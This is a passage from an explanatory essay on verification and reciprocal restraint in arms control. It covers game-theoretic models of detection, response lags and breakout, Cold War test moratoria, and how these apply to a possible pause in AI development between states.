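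The same method works in the example above. With *a* = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, the shortest punishment that deters cheating depends on the chance of detection.

| Detection chance (*b*) | Shortest effective punishment | Average value of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13 rounds of racing | 2.50 |
| 0.50 | 4 rounds | 2.73 |
| 0.90 | 2 rounds | 2.84 |

Better detection therefore has a second benefit. It lets the two sides use a milder punishment, so each false alarm does less damage.

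It also helps if the evidence shows who cheated. A cartel that sees a low price can infer only that something is wrong, not which firm is responsible, so all the firms suffer the price war. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which the folk theorem still holds when players see only noisy signals of each other's actions. The central condition is that, under some pattern of play, one player's cheating never produces the same distribution of signals as another's. The response can then transfer something from the suspect to the other side, as the penance described earlier does, instead of hurting both. Arms monitoring often meets this condition better than a market price does, since a suspicious explosion happens on a particular country's territory.

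### When a faster response is worse

A shorter lag always helps when monitoring is perfect, as the response-lag formula implies, but *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) found that it can hurt cooperation when signals are noisy. More patience still helps in the paper's model. But when the interest rate is low, reporting information sooner, or shortening the period for which players are committed to an action, reduces the scope for cooperation.

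For example, suppose a monthly reading looks suspicious 20 percent of the time when both sides comply and 60 percent of the time when one cheats. Suppose also that both sides value future payoffs almost as much as present ones. Racing for five months after every suspicious reading is then just enough to deter cheating, and the two sides average a payoff of 2 a month.

Suppose instead that they open the readings only every second month and retaliate only if both readings look suspicious. If both sides comply, they retaliate after 4 percent of reviews. Cheating in one of the two months raises the chance to 12 percent, and about 17 months of racing is enough to cancel the gain from cheating. Cheating in both months raises the chance to 36 percent, which is worse for the cheater. The punishment is longer but so much rarer that the average payoff rises to 2.5.

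This works only if neither side sees the first reading early. A side that knew the first month's reading was clean could cheat in the second month without risk, because a single suspicious reading no longer triggers anything.

So governments with ambiguous evidence may do better to collect more of it before they retaliate. The case for waiting is weaker if the evidence is clear from the start, and it fails if the violator can gain a decisive lead while the other side waits. In the example, waiting adds as much as a month to the detection delay, which is harmless if gaining that lead takes ten months but dangerous if it takes two.

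### What monitoring costs in money

Inspectors, sensors and laboratories also cost money. If each side pays *m* per round while the agreement lasts, compliance brings *c* − *m* instead of *c*, so each side loses less if the agreement collapses. Deterring cheating then requires a higher chance of detection. At *a* = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, a cost of 0.5 per round raises the lowest effective *b* from 21 to 26 percent, and a cost of 1 raises it to 37 percent. Gan's limit on what two countries would pay to monitor a pause follows from the same comparison with racing.

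Money is rarely the main obstacle. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think that the cost of monitoring is typically negligible compared with the costs of arming and war. They put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion. They concede that monitoring could be expensive enough to make a deal unviable, but suspect that this seldom happens.

### What monitoring costs in secrets

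Earlier work on arms races often took the limits of monitoring as given. Coe and Vaynman count George Downs and David Rocke's *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990) among the studies that looked for the best design of verification while assuming it might miss cheating. Coe and Vaynman object that a state can make its arms much easier to see by letting the other side inspect them, so a theory needs to explain why states so often refuse inspections when both would save money by not arming.

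Their model has two states, A and B, and only B can invest in arms. Each period, A either takes a costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces, or offers B a division of whatever they dispute. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it then chooses whether to invest in arms, which costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ in that period. At the start of the next period, A may receive a signal that B has invested. The signal is more likely if B is open to monitoring, and it never appears if B has not invested. A also learns at once if B's arming succeeds. The game ends if A takes the costly action or B rejects an offer.

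In a deal, A offers B better terms as long as B doesn't arm. Let τ be the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded. Let *R* be the most that A could offer B for complying, over what B would get after being caught, and *G* the gain to B from becoming armed instead of being caught. If B stays closed, a deal exists only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*R* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B expects to gain. Monitoring must therefore be closer when arming is faster or more decisive. A limit of zero nuclear weapons needs more monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because one secret weapon changes the balance of power much more.

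If A's spies and satellites can't meet this condition, B can open up. In the model, if opening up gives A no military advantage, a deal always exists, and it never needs perfect monitoring. Coe and Vaynman call this result counterintuitive, because it holds even when B could quickly gain a decisive new weapon and A could respond only slowly. They argue that with perfect monitoring, B's cheating would lead to the same outcome as having no deal, so A risks nothing by signing. This is true only if the deal hasn't slowed A's own response. That is a reasonable assumption when A has only offered B better terms, but not when A has shut down its own programme as part of a halt.

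Inspectors usually see more than what they came to inspect, though. They learn where a base is weak, how many other weapons it holds, or who guards the head of state. This information improves A's prospects in a war or an arms race, and A may decide to use it instead of keeping the deal. B can protect itself by shutting inspectors out before it arms, but then A knows at once that the deal is over.

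So a deal needs enough openness to deter B, but not so much that B is unsafe. Suppose deterring B takes a 50 percent chance of detection. If monitoring can reach the 70 percent level before A would be tempted to attack, the two can agree on any level between 50 and 70 percent. If it can reach only 40 percent, no deal is possible, even though both would be better off without the arms.

The model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of them would not change the results qualitatively and that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain, which fits the calculations above.

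### Evidence from negotiations

American and Soviet officials saw this problem early. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* quotes a 1951 CIA estimate that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". The CIA recommended limiting inspection to protect American secrets, although it thought only unrestricted inspection would ensure full Soviet disclosure. According to a secret American paper from 1963, Moscow's main worry was that access to its territory would give the United States better targets for a strike on Soviet forces.

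The two countries discussed a freeze on their missile forces in 1964. Washington publicly demanded extensive inspections and Moscow refused. In private, American officials didn't want Soviet inspectors at their own plants either. Yet the two sides agreed on missile limits in the SALT I negotiations a few years later, without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit reconnaissance satellites. The satellites could count launchers but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines. (The appendix dates SALT I to 1979, which was the year of SALT II. SALT I was signed in 1972.)

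The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Officials then noticed that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in America, and the CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether. Critics called the proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory. Negotiators later agreed on much narrower inspections.

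Soviet leaders changed their minds too. When they discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the military without changing the balance of power.

Secrets can be damaging even when an ally learns them. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which were easy to spot during the years they took to build. Limits on air and land forces would have needed inspections, which Britain refused. It had let some stocks of war material run dangerously low and feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

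The same problem made a false alarm worse in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman draw on work by Gregory Koblentz to argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections to protect his life, when the CIA was supporting plots against him and had penetrated the inspection teams. The security office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons that did not exist.

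These cases show convincingly that governments weighed the value of inspections against the secrets they would reveal, but they are less conclusive about how often this tradeoff prevented a deal. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of all arming over two centuries, but this figure doesn't show how much of that spending better monitoring would have prevented. The Soviet Union also had another reason to refuse a freeze in 1964, because the freeze would have locked in its numerical disadvantage. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes a related objection, that the problem of enforcing a deal matters only once both sides are seriously open to one.

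The INF case also fits two explanations. A new Soviet leadership came to power between the two rounds, so the shift may reflect new leaders as much as safer inspections. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises Vaynman's later book on how political change at home can enable arms control.

### Which technologies are hardest to monitor

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) trace much of the difficulty of monitoring to two properties of the technology. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy, which determines how much an inspector might learn beyond whether the state is complying.

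They classified 24 technologies. Some changed over time and count more than once, which gives 29 cases.

| | Few uses elsewhere | Many uses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 (2 cases) | Inspections reveal too much, but intelligence can often replace them: warships (16 cases) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need close inspection and can usually accept it: nuclear technology (6 cases) | The "dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, recent space technology (5 cases) |

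Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a satellite picture of the building reveals little about its purpose. But nuclear plants are isolated from most other military activity, so an inspector who sees everything inside learns little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would assure Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb.

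Space technology, by contrast, became harder to monitor. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American analysts could usually tell what they were for. By the 1980s, spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to disable it. Armed forces and businesses had also come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections that might help would reveal too much.

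Vaynman and Volpe also explain the success of SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman. American satellites had identified the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962, but military missiles were hard to tell apart from civilian space rockets because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the Soviets were putting their missiles in silos and launching larger, distinct rockets into space. On their account, this separation helped make the agreement possible, as did better satellite cameras.

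The five cases in the dead zone give the theory only modest support. One of them, biotechnology, produced the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe still count the case as support for their theory because the convention has major verification problems. That is fair if the question is whether states could verify a limit, but less so if it is whether they could agree on one.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone and think efforts to control it will face insurmountable problems, because only close access to a system's workings would reveal its purpose, and that access would expose too much else. This forecast goes beyond their evidence, since their rules for choosing cases exclude technologies that merely improve other weapons, and they describe AI as a technology that enables many others. Their argument also concerns military AI systems, so it applies less directly to the large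 data centres that train frontier models. Daley places these data centres somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A training cluster is big and uses a lot of power, but the same chips may serve commercial products and military programmes.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with a technology instead of what they possess. Other states can then observe the effects without inspecting the machines. Vaynman and Volpe admit that a response would come only after the damage, so such limits don't help against a breakout.

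### Can better technology solve the problem?

One answer is to build instruments that show whether a state is complying and reveal nothing else. The INF negotiators needed one for a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The missiles had the same first stage, but their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could check those dimensions without anyone opening the container. Coe and Vaynman treat the scanner as an important reason both sides came to see inspections as safe. Some suspicion remained, and Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images covered several centimetres more than the agreement allowed.

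A trusted third party can do a similar job by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state has complied. But both sides have to trust that it is impartial and that its staff includes no spies, a trust that broke down in Iraq.

A government that monitors with its own satellites doesn't need access to its rival's sites, and the rival doesn't have to trust an inspector. The disadvantage is that negotiators can limit only what the satellites can see, such as the missile silos limited by SALT I.

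Daley accepts that modern sensors can make monitoring less intrusive but argues that better analysis can also make agreement harder. Software that can detect a banned training run can also infer sensitive details from reports that look harmless. Regular reports on total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with data on power consumption, hiring and publications, they might reveal when the next model is due. A rival can also store the data and analyse it again with later systems, so a government deciding what to disclose has to consider what future tools might find.

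Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access. The restrictions leave doubts about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard takes more access, which renews the fear of spying.

In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analytics let A learn more from the same access, which lowers both the minimum openness that an agreement needs and the maximum that B considers safe. The room for agreement shrinks only if the maximum falls faster than the minimum. Satellites mostly lowered the minimum, because they showed outdoor objects that the agreement counted. Software that combines many sources could easily lower the maximum more. Daley describes a mechanism but gives no measurements, so how often this would happen is unknown.

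Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability", meaning that monitors should separate the proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what they collected, kept and disclosed. A zero-knowledge protocol, which uses cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, could do some of this. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley says nobody has shown that this would work across a whole regime against a hostile state. It also can't limit what the state's intelligence services learn from other sources.

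### Three inspections or seven?

A government that knew an instrument's error rates perfectly would still have to decide how much error to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Daley treats each number as a government's political judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept, and neither came from seismology. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so the number of inspections wasn't the only reason the talks failed.

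Suppose instruments record 100 unidentified tremors in a year, and ten of them are secret tests. Inspectors visit the sites of randomly chosen tremors and always recognise a test. Three visits give them a 27 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits give them a 53 percent chance.

Whether a 27 percent chance of detection is adequate depends on how much a year of secret testing is worth. If *t* is 5, *c* is 3, *p* is 1 and δ is 0.9 a year, the formula for cooperation requires a detection chance of only 11 percent when there are no false alarms, so three visits are more than enough. If *t* is 9, the requirement rises to 33 percent, so three visits are too few but seven are enough. Officials who agree on all the facts about earthquakes could therefore still disagree about the treaty because they have different views of what the Soviet Union would gain from a few hidden tests.

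A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of verification politics, notes that the effect was real but that its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment. Opponents of a ban chose assumptions that made evasion look easy, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the consequences for a state that got caught. The treaty that the two governments signed later in 1963 did not cover underground tests, the category that needed intrusive verification.

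Joint technical work can narrow disputes about verification before the parties commit to their positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts developed and tested methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks a similar group for AI would have to work in much shorter cycles.

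## Does quick reversal make an agreement stronger or weaker?

Better monitoring shortens the detection delay, *D*, but not the reversal time, ℓ, which depends on what a government gave up under the agreement. A government that has only suspended sanctions can restore them within weeks, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed, but one that has scrapped its missiles may need years to build new ones.

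### The case for keeping a way back

Quick reversal deters cheating by shortening the response lag, just as early detection does. It also makes restraint less risky to try, because a government whose rival turns out to be a racer loses less before it can respond. The table shows how confident a side must be that its rival will reciprocate, calculated as before but with the response lag in place of a round. It uses the standard payoffs, a detection delay of three months and ρ = 1 per year.

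| Reversal time (ℓ) | Response lag (*L*) | Lowest confidence at which restraint is the better bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 17% |
| 1 month | 4 months | 25% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 48% |
| 5 months | 8 months | 90% |

A government that can immediately resume what it paused can try restraint with a rival it largely distrusts, while one that would need five months to resume has to be nearly certain that its rival will reciprocate.

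Quick reversal also makes the threat more believable, as long as reversing costs little. In Gan's example of a pause between two AI powers, a country that catches its rival cheating in time gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts development and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it restarts. If rehiring researchers and rebuilding data centres cost more than 0.4, the country would do better to wait, and its rival could cheat without fear of a response. The country would also prefer to wait, however fast it could restart, if the chance of catastrophe in a mutual race were above about 53 percent instead of 40.

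### When steps cannot be undone

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied the opposite extreme, a game in which two players choose how much to cooperate in each round and can never lower their level. Cooperating more reduces a player's own payoff and raises the other's. One of the paper's applications is disarmament, since complex weapons may be hard to rebuild once destroyed.

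A player that can't reverse its earlier steps can punish a cheat only by refusing to take more. This rules out going straight to full cooperation, because if one player did so and the other didn't, the first would have nothing left to withhold.

In their worked example, a player's payoff is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. The pair does best at level 1, where each player gets 0.5 a round. If δ is 0.8 and the players can reverse their steps, they can go to level 1 immediately, because the condition for permanent reversion requires a δ of only (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0) = 0.5. If they can't reverse their steps, the highest level they can sustain in each round is 0.4 + c²/1.6, where c is the previous round's level.

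| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of cooperation | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Cooperation stops short of 1 because a player loses from its own step now but gains from the other's next step a round later. At level 0.8, a player loses 0.8 per unit from a small further step. It gains 1 per unit from the other player's answering step, which is worth 0.8 after discounting, so it would lose more than it gains by going beyond that level.

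The discounted average payoff on this path is 0.4 a round, a fifth less than the players could get if steps were reversible. Most of the loss comes from the slow start, since a level of 0.8 already gives a payoff of 0.48. The loss shrinks toward zero as the players become more patient.

The result also depends on the shape of the payoffs. If costs and benefits rise in a straight line up to full cooperation, the players can get as close to it as they like when δ is greater than the ratio of cost to benefit, but can't cooperate at all when δ is lower.

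Lockwood and Thomas's model partly answers the problem of the last weapons site, which is that no further closure depends on closing it. Their equilibria have no last step, because the players keep raising their cooperation by ever smaller amounts and never reach the limit. Disarming states can imitate this only for a while, because they can't close ever smaller fractions of a missile silo.

In an extension, Lockwood and Thomas let the players reverse a small part of their cooperation. This increases both the gain from cheating and the severity of the punishment, and they find that the second effect is larger. If payoffs are linear, this is true for any degree of reversibility. This is good evidence that retaliation works better when players can reverse their cooperation, but the model doesn't include a breakout. Payoffs depend only on the current levels of cooperation, so a cheater can never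 gain a permanent advantage.

Some irreversible steps strengthen an agreement. Chisik (1998) modelled trade partners that specialise and build capacity suited to each other's markets. The more they have invested, the more they lose if trade breaks down, so they can sustain lower and lower tariffs. In the notation used here, these investments lower *p*, the payoff after cooperation collapses. Scrapping missiles, by contrast, mainly removes a state's means of responding and doesn't tie it to its rival.

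### The violator can reverse quickly too

Whatever lets a compliant side resume quickly may also help a violator. An agreement survives an attempted breakout only if the compliant side can respond before the violator gains a decisive lead:

*D* + ℓ < *B*.

Suppose detecting a violation takes three months and reversal takes two more, so the compliant side responds after five months. If the violator needs 12 months to gain a decisive lead, the compliant side has seven months to spare. If the violator needs only four, the response comes a month too late.

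In the second case, the agreement passes the test if the compliant side cuts its reversal time to less than one month. But if the violator needs only three months, no reversal time is short enough, because detection alone takes that long.

Cheating can be profitable even when an agreement passes this breakout test. With the standard payoffs and ρ = 2, the longest lag that deters cheating is about 4.2 months. With a five-month lag, a party would therefore have reason to cheat for a temporary gain, even if a decisive lead took a year.

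The test also treats *D* as a fixed number, while in Gan's model inspectors find a secret programme at a random time. Each month a country needs to restart therefore leaves inspectors one month less to find the programme. If a breakout takes 12 months and the other country can restart at once, a 32 percent chance of finding the programme within those 12 months is enough to deter cheating. If restarting takes six months, inspectors have only six months to reach the same 32 percent, so they must find violations at twice the rate. In both cases, an attempted breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time. The agreement holds because neither country wants to take that gamble, but a government that misjudged its odds might still cheat.

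Sometimes quick reversal makes no difference to the breakout test. Suppose both sides have given up the same thing and each needs *r* months to restore it. The violator then needs another *k* months to turn it into a decisive lead. The reversal time is *r* and the breakout time is *r* + *k*, so the test *D* + *r* < *r* + *k* reduces to *D* < *k*.

| Months to restore (*r*) | Response arrives (*D* = 3) | Decisive lead (*k* = 4) | Time to spare |
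|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | month 4 | month 5 | 1 month |
| 12 | month 15 | month 16 | 1 month |

The violator keeps the same three-month head start in both rows. A moratorium on nuclear tests is roughly like this, since either side can resume testing, as the Soviet Union did in 1961.

Slow restoration can still help if it makes cheating easier to see. A state that has to rebuild a factory gives satellites more to photograph than one that only has to unlock it, so *D* may be shorter. Limits built into chips might slow both sides similarly.

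Quick reversal helps most when the violator doesn't have to restore anything. If the violator has kept a secret programme running all along, it needs only *k* months, and the test becomes *D* + *r* < *k*. Each month the compliant side cuts from its reversal time then adds a full month to its margin.

### What a race to rearm would look like

Schelling had been asking since the early 1960s whether deterrence would still work in a disarmed world. He returned to the question in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), when several former American statesmen were calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons. He objected that hardly anybody had examined what would happen if a major war broke out after abolition. There were no nuclear weapons in 1939 either, and the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended.

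Schelling thought that whether a country "has" the bomb depends on how many weapons it could produce and how soon. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army. He answered that it doesn't really, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons, but he thought India, which had already built some, might need a few weeks or less. Abolition would leave this ability in place. He also thought inspectors would struggle to find hidden material, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer compartment.

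So when war looked likely, each former nuclear power would have to assume that the others were rearming, and would rush to do the same. Schelling imagined that the first to finish might use its few weapons against its rivals' laboratories and stocks, demand surrender and keep building. It might instead threaten to attack unless its rivals let its inspectors in to dismantle their programmes. He expected a world of "hair-trigger mobilization plans" in which every crisis would be a nuclear crisis.

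In the breakout test, *k* would be close to zero, because the first few weapons would be decisive. They could also destroy the rival's means of rearming, so its reversal time would no longer matter. Two countries that could each rearm in eight weeks would still be in danger, since one might start a few days earlier.

The next table gives invented payoffs for two such countries in a crisis.

| | B waits | B rearms |
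|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | −5, 2 |
| **A rearms** | 2, −5 | 0, 0 |

Both countries want peace, and neither would rearm if it were sure that the other was waiting. But waiting is better for A only if A is more than 83 percent sure that B is waiting too. If A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B has already started rearming, A starts too. B knows this, which gives it a reason to start before A does.

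The railway mobilisations of 1914 had the same effect. Schelling describes them in *Arms and Influence* as a mechanism that was both hard and dangerous to stop once it had started, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026).

Reducing the harm to whichever country comes second would solve this problem, but making both countries faster wouldn't. If the harm of coming second were 1 instead of 5, waiting would be the better choice at any confidence above 50 percent. Cold War strategists reasoned in a similar way. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) describes their idea of stability, in which superpowers would be less likely to fight if they protected their weapons for use in retaliation, but a disarmed country has no such weapons.

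Schelling had a related worry about partial measures, such as storing warheads away from their missiles. An enemy could prevent the warheads' return by destroying the store or blocking the road to the missiles, even though the step looks easy to reverse. Putting the warheads back during a crisis could also look like preparation for an attack. He mentioned a crash agreement as one possible way out of a rearmament race. Both sides would build small deterrent forces while the existing inspectors watched.

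Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, thought Schelling had exaggerated the power of a few bombs. He drew on Ward Wilson's work to argue that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, Union forces burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the war ended only when the Confederate armies faced certain defeat. Bollfrass also expected a disarmed world to have better enforcement, with a swift conventional response to any violation. He agreed that responsible governments would keep plans to rearm, but thought they would weigh the consequences before acting on them.

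They disagree mainly about *B*. If a handful of weapons gives no decisive lead, a country that starts second has time to catch up, and the urge to strike first is weaker. But Bollfrass assumes that the great powers had already accepted this view and improved their relations, since otherwise they would not have disarmed. That assumption is plausible when they sign. A crisis decades later might involve different leaders, and fear that a rival believes in a decisive first strike would be enough to start the race.

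### What a cheap gesture reveals

A state also reveals little about its intentions by taking a step it can easily undo. If a government suspends a weapons programme that it can restart tomorrow, its rival learns almost nothing, because a government planning to cheat could do the same.

Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) models how states can reassure each other with costly signals. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

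Suppose winning a rival's cooperation is worth 6 to a trustworthy state, which wants it to last, and 4 to an untrustworthy state, which plans to exploit it. The rival learns nothing from a gesture that means giving up 1, because both kinds of state would make it. A gesture that means giving up 5 is worthwhile only for the trustworthy state, so it is convincing. Neither state would give up 7. If the untrustworthy state valued exploitation at 8, no gesture could distinguish the two.

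*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies the model to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's reassurance strategies. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support. They contrasted it with the view of offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other. The experiments can show whether people respond to costly signals as the model predicts, but the subjects risk far less than a government that might lose a war.

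A state that can quickly reverse its commitment limits its losses if the other side cheats, but that same ability makes its restraint weak evidence of good faith.

But a conditional commitment may not need evidence of good faith, since the tacit restraint that Schelling described depends on how each side expects the other to respond, not on trust. A government that is willing to cheat but sees that it would gain nothing by cheating will match its rival's restraint just as a trustworthy one would. The rival only has to see that the government has restrained itself.

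This reply is convincing for small steps that give neither side a chance to win outright. It is weaker once breakout is possible, because an untrustworthy state can match every gesture for years and then cheat when a decisive lead is within reach. Its good record shows only that matching served its interests until then. Before a state gives up something it can't quickly restore, it has good reason to want evidence that takes a greater sacrifice to provide.

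### Fast and slow on each side

The table combines the two speeds, again with a detection delay of three months. A fast violator needs four months to gain a decisive lead, and a slow one needs 12. A compliant side needs half a month to return if it is fast and five months if it is slow.

| | Compliant side returns quickly | Compliant side returns slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Violator gains a decisive lead slowly** | The response comes 8.5 months before the lead is decisive. Rivals who distrust each other can try the agreement, and cheating brings only a short-lived gain. | The response comes 4 months before the lead is decisive. Each side takes a large risk by joining, so the agreement needs early detection, small steps or costly reassurance. |
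| **Violator gains a decisive lead quickly** | The response comes only half a month before the lead is decisive. A late warning can be fatal, and a false alarm in a crisis can start a race to move first. | The response comes 4 months after the lead is decisive. The threat to resume can't stop a breakout, and a cautious government won't join unless something else blocks the violator's path. |

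## How has reciprocal restraint without a treaty fared?

Nuclear rivals have several times restrained themselves on condition that the other side did the same, without signing anything. Most of these commitments covered nuclear tests. Several collapsed, although by the reasoning so far such commitments should be among the easiest to keep. A government that keeps a test site ready can resume testing quickly, and a few tests don't give a decisive lead over a rival that already has an arsenal. Slow detection was rarely the main reason for the collapses.

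### The test moratorium of 1958–61

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally stopping nuclear tests. Burr and Montford write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), their edited collection of declassified American documents, that this put Washington under great political pressure, since fallout from atmospheric tests was alarming people around the world. On 22 August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop for one year if the Soviet Union and Britain stopped too. All three hurried through a last round of tests in September and October, and agreed to open talks on a permanent ban in Geneva on 31 October.

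The Soviet Union then tested twice more in early November. Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its promise, but he kept the promise anyway, much as a generous tit-for-tat player would. At the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to give notice first. Khrushchev had already said that the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did. From then on, the moratorium consisted of little more than these statements.

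Scientists from both blocs had worked out in 1958 how to monitor a test ban. They concluded, as Burr and Montford report, that 170 control posts could detect any atmospheric test of at least one kiloton and nine in ten underground tests of five kilotons or more. The governments never agreed on who would staff the posts, so each side relied on its own instruments. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would accept an imperfect system because he thought it would deter cheating well enough, but conservative Republican senators insisted on an ironclad one.

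The moratorium did not stop either side from preparing to test. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists in July 1961 to expect tests to resume that autumn. The Soviet government announced the decision at the end of August and broke the moratorium on 1 September. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, it conducted 31 tests in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

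Moscow had announced this violation, so the United States didn't need to detect it. Kennedy ordered underground tests to resume in his *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961) on 5 September, and they began in the middle of the month. But American atmospheric tests did not resume until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet ones, partly because Kennedy tried diplomacy first. A compliant side's reversal time therefore includes the time its leaders take to decide.

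Khrushchev could hardly have expected the United States not to respond. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, whether to resume tests dominated arms control discussions early in Kennedy's presidency. A Gallup poll in July 1961 found that Americans favoured testing by two to one. Burr and Montford point to pressure on Khrushchev from his own military and to the unfolding crisis over West Berlin. The *White House Statement Following the President's Meeting With the National Security Council* (1961), in the American Presidency Project's archive, called the Soviet announcement "atomic blackmail" and said Kennedy was confident in the size of the American stockpile.

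The threat to resume testing deters only a government that would rather have nobody test than have everybody test (*c* > *p* in the notation used here). If a government values the two equally, the longest tolerable response lag is zero, and if it prefers mutual testing, no response is fast enough to deter it. By the summer of 1961, Khrushchev may well have preferred a round of tests by both sides to a continued moratorium, in which case better seismometers would not have saved the moratorium.

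The moratorium's collapse also made another one harder to arrange. When Kennedy announced in March 1962 that the United States would resume atmospheric tests, he cited the secret Soviet preparations and said the country would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

### Osgood's way out of a race

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a different approach that year in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces a series of small concessions in advance, carries out each on schedule, and invites the other to respond with its own concessions. It keeps its nuclear deterrent throughout, so no single step puts it in serious danger. If the rival reciprocates, the next steps can be larger. If the rival exploits a step, the first side resists on that point and continues the rest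 of the plan.

Tit for tat works well once two sides are cooperating, but two tit-for-tat players who start out racing will race forever, since each copies the other. GRIT is meant to break this deadlock by having one side restrain itself several times before it expects anything in return. With the standard payoffs, a side that restrains itself while the other races gets 0 points instead of 1, so it would lose 3 points over three such rounds. If each step is only a tenth of the full concession, it would lose 0.3 points, while full mutual restraint would earn it 2 extra points in every later round.

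*Inducing Trust* (Pilisuk and Skolnick, 1968) tested the idea in the laboratory. Students played a prisoner's dilemma set up as an arms race, deciding over many rounds how many missiles to convert into factories. Some played each other. Others faced a programmed opponent that either matched their previous level of disarmament or went slightly further, and in some versions it honestly announced its moves beforehand. Students disarmed more against the opponent that went further than they did against each other, although matching also helped.

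In the 1970s and 1980s, Svenn Lindskold and colleagues ran a series of experiments closer to Osgood's full proposal. Their programmed opponent said it would cooperate, then did so, and retaliated if the player took advantage. Players generally cooperated more with this opponent than with a competitive or erratic one. The experiments support the idea that announcing a step and then carrying it out helps people see it as an invitation. But governments, unlike students playing for a few dollars, have generals to persuade and can build missiles in secret, so the experiments are weak evidence of how far a government would go.

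### Kennedy's initiative of 1963

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He also announced new talks in Moscow. Atmospheric tests are hard to hide, so neither side needed inspectors on the other's territory to detect a violation. This helps reconcile the pledge with his vow of the previous year.

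The pledge was also fairly easy to reverse, because American laboratories could keep testing underground. Both sides kept their weapons scientists at work while giving up the kind of test that caused the most fallout.

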